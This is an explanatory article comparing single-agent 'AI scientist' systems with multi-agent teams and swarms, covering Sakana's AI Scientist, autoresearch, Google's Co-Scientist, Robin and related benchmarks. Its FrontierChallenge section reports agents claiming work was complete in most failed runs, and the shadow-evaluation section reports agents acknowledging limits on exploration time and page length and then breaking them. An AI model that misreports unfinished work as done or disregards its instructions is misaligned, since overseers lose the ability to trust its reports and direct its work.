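# Lone AI scientists or swarms of agents: how automated research is organised and what follows for science

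## What an AI scientist is and what a swarm of research agents is

Automated research is the use of AI systems for work scientists would otherwise do: reading the literature, choosing a hypothesis, running experiments, analysing data and writing the paper. Computers have done some of these tasks for decades. More recently, language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text) have become good enough at planning and writing code to link many of these tasks together. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University, describes such systems as a growing part of everyday research at the leading AI companies and adds that some observers already expect the full automation of AI research to follow.

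People who build automated research systems, or forecast what they will do, tend to imagine either an AI scientist or a swarm. An AI scientist is a single AI system meant to carry a research project from question to written result. A swarm is many agents that work on one research aim at the same time and can use one another's results. In both cases, an agent is a language model that a program connects to tools and runs in a loop so that it can carry out a multi-step task.

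### From a model to a team of agents

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a search product made by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It gives the example of finding the names of all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. This is clerical work, and only the amount of it makes it hard.

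A model alone could not do this. It takes in text, puts out text and stops. It has no memory between calls and cannot open a web page. If asked for the board members, it could answer only from what it had learned in training, some of which would be out of date. A harness is the program that runs the agent and gives it tools, memory and instructions. When the model's output contains a request for a web search, the harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness ends the run.

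Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines an agent with the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". One author had heard many explanations of "harness" at a machine-learning conference and could not see why they differed. Some engineers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. Using "harness" for everything except the model is simpler and loses little.

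The amount of work becomes a problem because a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time. This limit, the context window, is measured in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average token at about three quarters of an English word. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's recent models have a window of one million tokens, or around 750,000 words at that ratio, and its other models have 200,000 tokens. Everything the agent works with takes up space in the window, including the instructions, every web page it has opened and the model's own earlier output. As the window fills, the model gets worse at recalling and using what is there, an effect that engineers call context rot. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's programming agent Codex, likewise warns that logs and exploration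 notes bury the useful information and make the session less reliable. A bigger window helps, but the agent looking for board members still ends up with hundreds of pages of company websites that it needed only for a few names each.

One way around the limit of a single context window is to start more agents. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts and briefs, and an orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to other agents and collects their results. In Anthropic's system, the orchestrator, or lead agent, writes a plan and saves it outside its context window. It then starts subagents, each with its own window. In a search for companies' board members, one subagent might get the first batch of companies and another the next. Each reads its own pages and returns a short list of names, so the pages never take up room in the lead agent's window. The lead agent combines the lists and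 decides whether to start more subagents, and a final agent adds the citations.

A lead agent has to give its subagents detailed instructions. When one of Anthropic's early lead agents instructed its subagents only to "research the semiconductor shortage", one studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

Anthropic reports that the system with subagents found the correct answers on the board-member task, while a single agent searching step by step did not. This is one anecdote from the company that sells the product, and the two systems probably used different numbers of tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. A better test would give a single agent the same total number of tokens as the multi-agent system, which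 is called an equal-budget comparison. Still, the use of subagents caught on. By March 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) could list seven coding tools with documentation for subagents or similar features, including tools from OpenAI, Google and Mistral.

### The substitute and the fleet

An AI scientist substitutes for a person. An early example is Sakana AI's AI Scientist, which Clark (2024), in *Import AI 383*, described as coming up with research ideas, running the experiments and writing the papers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, means a very large number of such workers when he speaks of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

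An AI system that can fill the role of a scientist needs no new institution around it, because laboratories already know how to work with a new colleague. They agree on a question, wait, and read the draft. A single agent also has no hand-offs in which details can get lost. In *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, part of the manual for its programming tool, Anthropic advises against using a team when each step depends on the one before, as it does in much research.

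The substitute is also easy to count, which makes it popular with forecasters. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five AI researchers to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, had replaced each employee of an AI company. That gives 900 times the intellectual labour, but only if each copy can do a human worker's job.

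Goldhaber and Hoogland (2025) think the first AI scientist is the wrong thing to wait for. In *Building AI Research Fleets*, written in January 2025 for people in AI safety, they say the field expected research automation but focused on that first AI scientist and how to give it the right goals. They instead propose a research fleet, an organisation of specialised agents under human direction.

They argue from history that new technologies rarely replace workers one for one. The industrial revolution split the craftsman's job into small repeatable tasks on an assembly line, rather than producing a mechanical craftsman. Algorithmic trading turned the trading desk into a mixture of bots, mathematicians and engineers, rather than producing a faster trader. They reason that a new technology has its own strengths and limitations, and that people get its full benefit only by rearranging the work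 around the limitations. They allow that AI systems may one day be better than people at everything, but they expect the job of "researcher" to change beyond recognition along the way.

Goldhaber and Hoogland use the term "institutional overhang" to mean that AI systems have improved faster than people have learned to organise work around their weaknesses. Factories needed quality control and new forms of management before they could benefit from the assembly line, and trading firms needed risk controls. Goldhaber and Hoogland think research institutions now need similar changes, and that the big AI companies are ahead of the universities because they already have standard workflows and engineers who move between projects.

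In one imagined laboratory, some agents prove theorems, some review literature, and others run experiments or analyse results. Every human researcher becomes a manager, receiving updates and requests for guidance from the agents in charge of projects instead of writing careful prompts.

Goldhaber and Hoogland see the apparent wastefulness of such a fleet as an advantage. Thousands of agents would try slight variations of one approach, and nearly all would fail. Hundreds in a shared chat would process the same tokens repeatedly. They cite Ford's surplus of standard parts, shipping containers that sailed half empty and the idle computers of early cloud companies as precedents, and say that the excess brought flexibility and scale in each case.

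The history behind these analogies is selective, since automatic lifts replaced lift operators more or less one for one. A deeper difficulty is that the assembly line gained partly because each worker had to learn only one operation. A language model has already learned both the statistics and the biology, and every copy knows them equally well. Any benefit from splitting work among these copies must therefore come from something else, such as room in the context window or time saved by working in parallel. In response, one could cite AI Prospects' *Orchestrating Intelligence*, which holds that knowledge has a small general core surrounded by increasingly specialised domains, and that specialised models under an orchestrating one fit that shape. That would be a reason for specialists even among machines, but only if they were different models, and many fleets would consist of one model under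 different instructions.

Wasting most research attempts makes sense only if the successful ones are easy to find. The examples obscure this condition, because anyone can see that a container is half empty. With a thousand research attempts, somebody has to find the one that succeeded, and unless that takes little effort, the other 999 are just a burden. Goldhaber and Hoogland do recognise the quality problem. Their recommendations include "Beware AI slop" twice, and they tell organisations to treat early mistakes as practice in quality control. They also advise groups to work forwards from their existing workflows, which fits a little awkwardly with the thousands of agents but is probably the better guide to what a laboratory should do now.

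One commenter on the post objected to the word "fleet" because it assumes a crowd of specialised agents working together, which is only one possible architecture. In finance, much of the automation consists of ordinary tools, plug-ins and helpers that nobody would call bots. The commenter expected research to end up with an odd mixture of systems that replace some researchers outright, scripts for particular experiments, and perhaps agents that monitor other work. Another commenter raised a similar objection to the idea of an AI "remote worker". Companies create roles because they expect people to fill them, this commenter argued, but something quite unlike a worker might meet the need behind a role.

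The objection seems right, and it applies to "AI scientist" as much as to "fleet". Both terms imply how the parts fit together before anyone has shown that they fit together well.

### Four questions inside "one or many"

A thousand copies of one model working on the same conjecture could be counted as one scientist or as a thousand. A reader of Hugging Face's glossary suggested distinguishing an agent definition, the file that describes how an agent behaves, from an agent instance, a running process that a computer creates from that file. The thousand copies are then a thousand instances of one definition. The number of instances is the one to use when working out the cost of computing time, and Forethought's figure of 900 is a count of instances. Whether the copies' agreement is evidence depends instead on the number of models. Copies of one model have learned from the same text and are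 likely to make the same mistakes, so a proof that all thousand accept may have had something closer to one referee than to a thousand.

So "one or many" has to be split into separate questions about how many agents run at once, whether they use the same model, whether they have different roles, and who directs them.

Agents with different roles may run on the same model or on different ones. In Anthropic's manual for agent teams, one sample request asks for three agents to think about a piece of software, one focusing on the user's experience, one on the technical design and one acting as devil's advocate. All three run on the lead agent's model unless the user or a setting names another. The company's 2025 research system used a larger model, Claude Opus 4, as the lead agent and a smaller one, Claude Sonnet 4, for the searches.

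How agents are directed varies just as much. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes several arrangements for programmers. A person can hand out independent tasks and check back later; an agent can delegate tasks and collect the results; a lead agent can supervise a group; or a script can contain the plan, so that no model decides at each turn what comes next. Within a team, the lead agent may assign the tasks, or each agent may take the next open one from a shared list, which leaves the lead agent less to do.

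| Arrangement | How many at once? | Same model? | Different roles? | Who directs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single long-running agent | One | Yes | No, one agent does every stage | A person sets the aim; the agent plans the steps |
| Orchestrator with subagents | One lead agent and a few to dozens of others | Either; sometimes a larger model leads | Lead agent and workers; the workers may differ only in their briefs | The lead agent |
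| Role-based team | Usually a handful | Either | Yes, by design | A lead agent, a person or a fixed script |
| Leaderless swarm | Many, possibly thousands | Either; often copies of one model | Not necessarily | No agent; each picks its work from shared tasks or results |

These are pure types, and the names people use for real systems do not match them. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* describes a team with a leader. Yager's *Towards a science exocortex* (2024) uses "swarm" for specialised agents that communicate with each other and bring only the most important decisions to the one researcher they serve, which is close to what Goldhaber and Hoogland later called a fleet. An AI scientist can also contain a team. Google's AI co-scientist has separate agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, so it belongs with the role-based teams, but the scientist who uses it deals with one system.

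Even a single long-running agent resembles a swarm in that it may have to rely on summaries of earlier work. When its context window is nearly full, the system usually compacts the record by replacing the older part with a summary, and the agent continues from there. After several rounds of compaction, the agent writes its conclusion from a summary of summaries of its first experiments. Much like a lead agent reading a subagent's report, it lacks whatever the summary left out.

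## One agent carrying a project from start to finish

The best-known attempt at an AI scientist is Sakana AI's AI Scientist, from 2024. For each new topic, that version needed a person to write a template of working experiment code that the system could modify. It then ran a series of experiments, each building on the one just before it. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that writes its own code from scratch and can return to an earlier experiment and branch off from there.

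### The AI Scientist, step by step

The 2025 version starts from a broad topic that a person puts in the prompt. It writes ideas as short research proposals, each with a title, a hypothesis and a list of experiments. As it writes them, it searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, to check whether somebody has already had the idea.

The system runs its experiments in four stages. It builds a minimal version that runs, tunes settings such as the learning rate, carries out the main experiments, and then removes components one at a time to see which matter. At each step, a language model writes a plan and code, which the system runs. If the code crashes, the system marks the attempt as buggy and stores the error message for a later repair. If the code runs, a model that can read images checks the graphs, and a missing legend also counts as a bug. The system then picks several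 earlier attempts to repair or improve and runs the new versions in parallel. At the end of each stage, a language model chooses the best attempt, and the next stage starts from that one alone.

The system writes the paper in one pass and then revises it, checking the figures against their captions and the length against the page limit. Finally, a model reviews the paper and scores it as a conference referee would. Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)* reports a balanced accuracy of about 69% for the 2024 version's reviewer; guessing would get 50%.

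The AI Scientist fits the picture of the lone scientist because it carries a single line of work from stage to stage and produces one paper. It is not strictly one agent, though, since it includes a manager agent and runs attempts in parallel.

Yamada and colleagues tested it by submitting three of its papers, with the organisers' agreement, to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as arranged. The other two did not score high enough to be accepted. The successful paper reported that a penalty added during training, meant to help a neural network combine familiar parts in new ways, had not helped. This suited the workshop, which was about negative results.

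People did more of the work than "fully AI-generated" suggests. The system produced about forty ideas, and the team picked three, ran each several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which student's work is ready to send out. The comparison is fair, but choosing the problem and judging when a paper is good enough are a large part of a professor's job. The team was testing only whether the system could succeed once, so the acceptance doesn't show how often it would.

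The team checked the code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which makes the results hard to trust. The team's account of the workshop reviews does not list this overlap among the reviewers' criticisms. Workshops also accept 60 to 80% of submissions, compared with 20 to 30% at the main conferences. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), who described the system in *Nature*, concede that the workshop's standard was lower.

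In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, one of the developers, says the system could become the basis for scientific communities of agents that build on one another's discoveries.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, released a much smaller system called autoresearch (Karpathy, 2026). It gives one agent the code for training a small language model and lets it experiment overnight. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change only if the score improves, and starts again. The person writes only a text file of instructions.

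The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the trained model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. The agent may edit only one file and cannot change the evaluator, the program that computes the score. The programming blog techntrek (2026) estimates that this setup allows about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred a night.

Autoresearch leaves out most of what the AI Scientist attempts, including the literature search and the paper. Karpathy set the research question, how low the number can go, in advance. This makes the loop sturdy, because the agent never has to judge for itself whether a result is good and can forget most of a failed experiment once it has discarded the change. For the same reason, the loop is a poor test of whether an agent can carry a long argument. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, Shen,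 Yi and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the loop in which a single agent made moderate early gains, then levelled off once it had used up the obvious changes.

### The argument for undivided context

The main reason to give one agent the whole project is that research decisions depend on one another. Suppose an agent analysing medical records leaves out one hospital because its dates look wrong. That choice affects which statistical test makes sense, how widely the conclusion applies, and which limitations the paper must report. The agent that made the choice has the reason in its context window, but a second agent that receives a file called "cleaned data" does not, and may not know that a hospital was left out.

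The best-known statement of this argument is *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), by Walden Yan of Cognition, which sells the programming agent Devin. Yan imagines an orchestrator that has to produce a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. It assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The background comes back looking like Super Mario, and the bird moves nothing like the one in the game. Giving both subagents the full request and the full history of the work would make such misunderstandings less likely. Even then, the bird and the background may have clashing visual styles, because neither subagent can see what the other is doing.

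Yan argued that "actions carry implicit decisions". An agent doing any piece of work settles many small questions that nobody wrote down, and agents working in parallel will settle some of them differently. People resolve such differences by talking to each other, but Yan thought the agents of 2025 could not do so reliably. He therefore recommended a single agent working in sequence, so that each step takes account of everything before it.

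The essay is based on Cognition's engineering experience and an example that Yan admits may seem contrived, and it contains no measurements. Yan also concedes that a long task overflows the context window. He proposes having a separate model compress the context, which he calls "hard to get right".

Ten months later, Yan (2026) narrowed the claim in *Multi-Agents*, reporting that extra agents do help as long as only one of them makes the changes. Cognition has a second agent review the code that Devin writes, and the company reports that this agent finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change. The review works best when the reviewing agent has seen none of Devin's earlier context. Yan attributes this partly to context rot, which affects an agent that has been working for hours but not one that starts fresh.

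This finding complicates his original advice to share everything. The full history helps an agent stay consistent, but it also contains every wrong assumption the agent has made. A failed test will often expose such an assumption in programming, but open-ended research may have no such test, so an agent can keep working consistently from a wrong assumption for days.

### Better models and less structure

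A different argument for the lone agent is that better models make the structure around them unnecessary. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe how they came to this view. The two Purdue University researchers had built several generations of tools for automated research, in which they directed the work and checked each result before the next step. None of the tools got far enough for them to judge its results. They then gave agents a statement of scope, a folder of papers, some software and an instruction to keep working until stopped, and had results within a day. They cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that simple methods that scale with computing power outperform carefully designed structure.

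The AI Scientist's history fits this too, since it needed templates in its 2024 version but not in its 2025 version. According to Scripps AI Enablement's summary of the *Nature* paper, the quality of the generated papers is linked to the capability of the underlying model.

But Gusev and Bernal Neira ended up running swarms. Their experience is evidence against approval steps and hand-built workflows, though it doesn't show how many agents a project should have. Most of their successful runs also used newer models, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from removing the steps and workflows.

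The harness, the structure around a model, still makes a large difference, at least for some models. *SciWorkBench* (2026) compares combinations of model and harness on 98 tasks from scientific workflows. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 47 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 33 in OpenAI's Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22 in Claude Code and 38 in Codex. The best combinations, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, both averaged about 57.

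### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of an agent with a whole project, though a very small one, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In what they call a shadow evaluation, they took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent and asked original authors to grade the result. The agents could not look up the findings because they were not yet on the web.

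One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, and received $3,000 of credit for model use and further credit for computing. Each project had one lead agent, which could start subagents.

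The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators who answered a survey question had expected errors the agents could not overcome. The people running the test had to fix one bug in the harness and ask for a more readable draft.

Both papers failed anyway. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the paper on detecting changed data got a 1. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, said the agent made "a huge leap" when it tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no useful signal existed there.

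According to the logs, the agents got into this position by starting with their most ambitious ideas, testing them on small or artificial datasets, dropping them when the tests failed, and moving on to less interesting ones. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches in fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that none could work, with more than a hundred hours left.

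Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. At any point they could have started a subagent with a clean context and the original question, but they rarely did. Early commitment is therefore not simply a result of having only one agent, since an orchestrator with many subagents can also fail to have any of them start over.

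The agents lost track of their instructions as the runs went on. They acknowledged the rules about exploration time and page limits, then broke them, and both papers were too long for the conference to consider. Kirgis and colleagues blame information lost during compaction. The harness bug also forced the agents to restart from a short summary, 14 times in one run and five in the other. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because both papers had the same faults. The paper from the run with 14 restarts did get the lower score, but two papers are too few to show whether the restarts were the reason.

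Neither agent used half of its credit for model use. The team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and that agent made the opposite mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly a hundred hours left. It found a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to the data, but otherwise it failed in much the same ways.

The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A more sympathetic referee might have given a 3. Still, the tiny hand-picked datasets and missed page limit are flaws regardless of a referee's sympathies. A better system around the same model might have helped. Google's ScientistTwo also uses Opus 4.8, and its reviewers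 rated its papers on a par with accepted ones, but it worked on problems that came with an automatic score.

### Unfinished work reported as finished

An agent that works alone for hours also has to report accurately on what it has done. In *FrontierChallenge*, Su, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 97 scientific workflows in fields such as quantum chemistry and materials science. The agents were given a question and data. In one task, the data were 18 microscope images of cells closing a wound, with the edge of the gap already marked. The agents had to measure the gap in each image, calculate how fast the cells moved, test for a difference between two groups, and hand in a script, two tables, two graphs and a report.

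A run passed only if it produced everything the task required and all of it was correct. The best combinations, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, each completed 20 of the 97 tasks. Their partial scores were much higher, at 88 and 87 out of 100.

For ten models running in Claude Code, the team also looked at each run's final message. In 641 of the 849 failed runs, the agent claimed to have completed the work, and in only 13 did it say that work was still going on. The agent also claimed completion in about 90% of successful runs. These figures imply that roughly 750 runs ended with a claim of completion, and about one in seven of those had passed.

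Part of this comes from the strict pass mark, an average of 99.9. A language model judged some of the requirements three times, so losing half a point in one round was enough to fail. In electrochemistry and environmental science, one system averaged 95 and still passed nothing. An agent that called such work complete was only slightly wrong. But in 61% of the runs that scored below 50, which had large gaps, the agent still used wording that suggested the work was complete. Each system also ran each task only once, and the team that made the benchmark works for Apodex, which entered its own model.

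That model completed 12 tasks as a team of agents and 10 as a single agent in Claude Code. Su and colleagues warn against reading much into the difference. The comparison did not hold budgets equal, and the team averaged nearly two hours per task, longer than any other system in the test.

### Longer tasks and newer models

Single agents do best when someone has already worked out the method. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave agents the data and code behind published studies and asked them to reproduce the results. Claude Code succeeded on 93.4% of the tasks and Codex on 62.1%. The tasks included only results that the supplied materials could reproduce, so these figures measure how often an agent can repeat an analysis already known to work.

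METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months for recent models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons.

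Sixteen hours of skilled work is a substantial piece of research, but a success rate of one half is poor if the next step depends on the result. METR also measured the horizon on software and research tasks whose outcome it can score. The two questions in the shadow evaluations had taken their authors months, and much of the difficulty was deciding what would count as an answer.

The tests with the worst results used models that are no longer the strongest. Gusev and Bernal Neira point to Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from research workflows, on which Opus 4.8 scored 10% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22%. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reached 53% and 65%, although those two figures come from the developers. The gain is large enough that a newer agent might not fail the shadow evaluations in the same way. It does not show that one would pass, because the benchmark's tasks, such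 as fitting a model or running a simulation, do not require the agent to choose the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers, with Opus 5 and Fable 5 among the models.

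## Splitting research into specialised roles

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could have asked a fresh subagent to question their plans, but they rarely did. Designers of role-based teams copy the division of labour in a laboratory and give each agent a fixed job, such as proposing ideas, criticising them or analysing data. The critic then reviews ideas even if the agent that proposed them didn't ask for a review.

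### How Google's Co-Scientist works

Co-Scientist produces hypotheses and research plans for scientists to test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) describes six specialised agents working under a Supervisor agent. All of them ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 models, so they differed mainly in their instructions and tools.

A scientist first types in a research goal, perhaps with some papers attached. The goal might be to find an existing drug that could treat amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Co-Scientist turns the goal into a list of constraints and criteria for judging hypotheses. The Supervisor then queues tasks and assigns agents to them.

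The Generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses. It can also script a debate among imaginary experts and keep the hypothesis they settle on. The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first does a quick review without web search to reject obviously flawed ideas, then searches for earlier work on the remaining ones. For a deeper review, it breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions, breaks those into smaller ones, and checks each separately. A false assumption invalidates the hypothesis only if the hypothesis depends on it.

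The Ranking agent runs a tournament using Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Each new hypothesis starts with 1,200 points. The agent compares hypotheses in pairs, raising the winner's rating and lowering the loser's, by more if the result was an upset. In the standard formula, a hypothesis rated *a* should beat one rated *b* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)), so a hypothesis with a 200-point lead should win about three times in four. The agent compares the leading hypotheses through debates of several turns and gives lower-ranked ones a single comparison that takes less compute.

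Two more agents work on the hypotheses in the tournament. The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, which helps remove duplicates and match similar ideas against each other. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining or simplifying the top-ranked ones, or by deliberately moving away from them. It never overwrites an old hypothesis, so a supposed improvement has to win its own matches.

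Finally, the Meta-review agent summarises the faults that keep coming up in reviews and debates, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round, without retraining the model. If 90% of the reviews of an ALS drug mention that it cannot get from the blood into the brain, the summary should ensure that every later review includes a check for this. The Supervisor meanwhile tracks which methods produce good hypotheses and shifts effort towards them. At the end, the scientist receives a ranked list of hypotheses and an overview of possible research directions.

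The hypothesis at the top of this list is the one Gemini picked most consistently in repeated comparisons, which may mean only that it was the easiest to argue for. Gottweis and colleagues found that ratings kept rising during runs on 203 research goals, but the ratings came from the tournament itself. They also ran a blind comparison on 11 goals, in which experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the overall average of 2.5. The comparison did not equalise computing budgets, and the team notes that some newer reasoning models were competitive in the tournament with much less computing.

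### From ranked list to laboratory

The best evidence for Co-Scientist comes from laboratory tests on cell cultures. Gottweis and colleagues first looked for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They gave 30 top-ranked candidates to oncologists, who picked five for testing. Three inhibited leukaemia cells. One of these, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with heavily pretreated patients, and Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in treatment.

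A harder test was to find drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against this cancer. Experts again chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It inhibited one line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for a line of non-cancerous cells, the kind of gap a treatment needs. But two of the other three leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the non-cancerous cells, at 870 and 1,750 nanomolar. So KIRA6 is a lead for some forms of the disease at most, and Gottweis and colleagues stress that none of these experiments replaces preclinical and clinical testing.

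For the leukaemia work on drug combinations, a clinician wrote the research goal in less than an hour, and choosing candidates from the results took about three hours. But those three hours included deciding which ideas deserved an experiment, which the tournament was supposed to help with. People also ran the experiments.

The second study was on liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Co-Scientist suggested three drugs, and two of them reduced fibrosis in small laboratory-grown pieces of human liver tissue. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Gary Peltz, the Stanford researcher who ran the study, had picked two other drugs himself from the literature, and neither helped. The result is striking, but if two of the five drugs work, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time by chance alone.

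In the third case, the researchers already knew the answer to the question they asked. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. They had found, but not yet published, that the pieces pick up tails from different viruses and use them to get into new hosts. Within two days, Co-Scientist put the same explanation at the top of its list. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to check whether his computer had been compromised, which it had not. Still, the team had supplied a well-posed question that it knew had an answer, and the evidence for the explanation came from the team's own experiments.

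### Robin and the Virtual Lab

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, goes one step further by analysing the results of experiments and proposing the next one. It grew out of separate tools, which Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) list in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*: three agents for searching the literature, one for planning how to make chemicals, and one, called Finch, for analysing data.

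FutureHouse tried Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and proposed existing drugs that might do this. Ghareeb (2026) explains in *Robin* that the team then tested these proposals in the laboratory. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists two hits: ripasudil, which doctors already use for other purposes, and a compound called KL001. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, and its analysis pointed to a possible new drug target.

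Finch's part is easier to check than most, because other people can analyse the same data. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts did so and confirmed Finch's conclusions. People did the lab work, though, and Nature Asia notes that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

Stanford's Virtual Lab follows the human model most literally, since its agents hold meetings. Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*. A principal investigator agent leads discussions among a critic agent and agents with different scientific specialities, and individual agents then carry out particular tasks. A human researcher gives high-level feedback. The agents built a computational method for designing nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and used it to design 92 of them against the coronavirus.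 In laboratory tests, two bound better to recent variants while still binding strongly to the original virus's spike protein. These results are a useful start on a treatment, but binding tests don't show whether the nanobodies would help a patient.

### Testing the assembly-line argument

All these teams are organised like human laboratories. It is unclear whether they should be, because the reasons humans specialise mostly don't apply to copies of one model.

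Specialisation saves people years of training. Goldhaber and Hoogland's fleet doesn't get this advantage if every agent is a copy of the same model. In Adam Smith's standard example of the division of labour, pin makers also became quicker by repeating one operation. Gemini doesn't become quicker at reviewing with practice, and describing it as an immunologist in its instructions doesn't give it any more knowledge of immunology.

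In 1832 Charles Babbage gave a justification that applies better to AI agents. If a factory divides the work, the owner pays skilled wages only for the steps that need skill. Models also differ in price and ability, so a team can save the expensive one for the hard parts. This justifies using different models, but a team can do that without giving any agent a title such as principal investigator.

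A specialised role could still help by giving an agent an empty context window, as it did for Cognition's code reviewer. But the benefit comes from the fresh context, which a copy without a role would also have.

A role also comes with an instruction, which affects how well the agent performs. When Gottweis and colleagues told the Ranking agent to stage a scientific debate between two hypotheses, it ranked good hypotheses more accurately than when they simply asked it to compare them, and their order influenced it less. More importantly, a fixed role ensures that an agent carries out the instruction, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations ignored some of theirs.

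Gottweis and colleagues also tested what various parts of Co-Scientist contributed, and one of the largest effects came from a tool, web search. When the Reflection agent rated the novelty of already published ideas, which should score low, it gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. The roles had smaller effects. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the Evolution agent's revisions raised precision from 70.9% to 75.4%. Feedback from the Meta-review agent helped reviewers tell correct answers from incorrect ones, raising their score (where 0.5 is chance) from 0.521 to 0.597 on one dataset and from 0.629 to 0.634 on GPQA. These tests can't separate the value of a role from the value of the extra work, because removing an agent also removes the tokens it would have used.

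Independent checking is the weakest argument for roles, because a critic running on the same model as the agent it criticises can catch slips but is likely to share that agent's misconceptions. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an experiment in which nine AI judges made so many of the same mistakes that the panel was worth about two independent votes. According to Nature Asia, Robin uses both OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Combining models from different companies might give a little more independence, though models trained on similar data also share errors.

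### A pipeline that worked and tools that got in the way

The strongest results for a team with fixed roles come from Google's ScientistTwo. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave the system 107 problems from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences and asked it to beat each paper's method.

In most stages, one agent produces something, a critic accepts it, rejects it or sends it back, and another agent makes the repairs. ScientistTwo starts by listing the weaknesses of the published method and collecting ideas for fixing them. It tries the most novel ideas on a small part of the data and runs only the promising ones in full. In later rounds, it builds new ideas from the record of successes and failures, and also tries some unused ideas from the original list so that the search does not get stuck near its starting point. A similar rule might have helped Kirgis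 and colleagues' agents, which soon narrowed their search.

ScientistTwo then removes parts of the winning method to see which ones matter, writes a paper, and sends it to a reviewer agent. If the reviewer's score is too low, other agents run extra experiments to answer the criticism. The process took two to three days and cost about $3,800 per problem on average in the 33 cases where the team worked out the cost.

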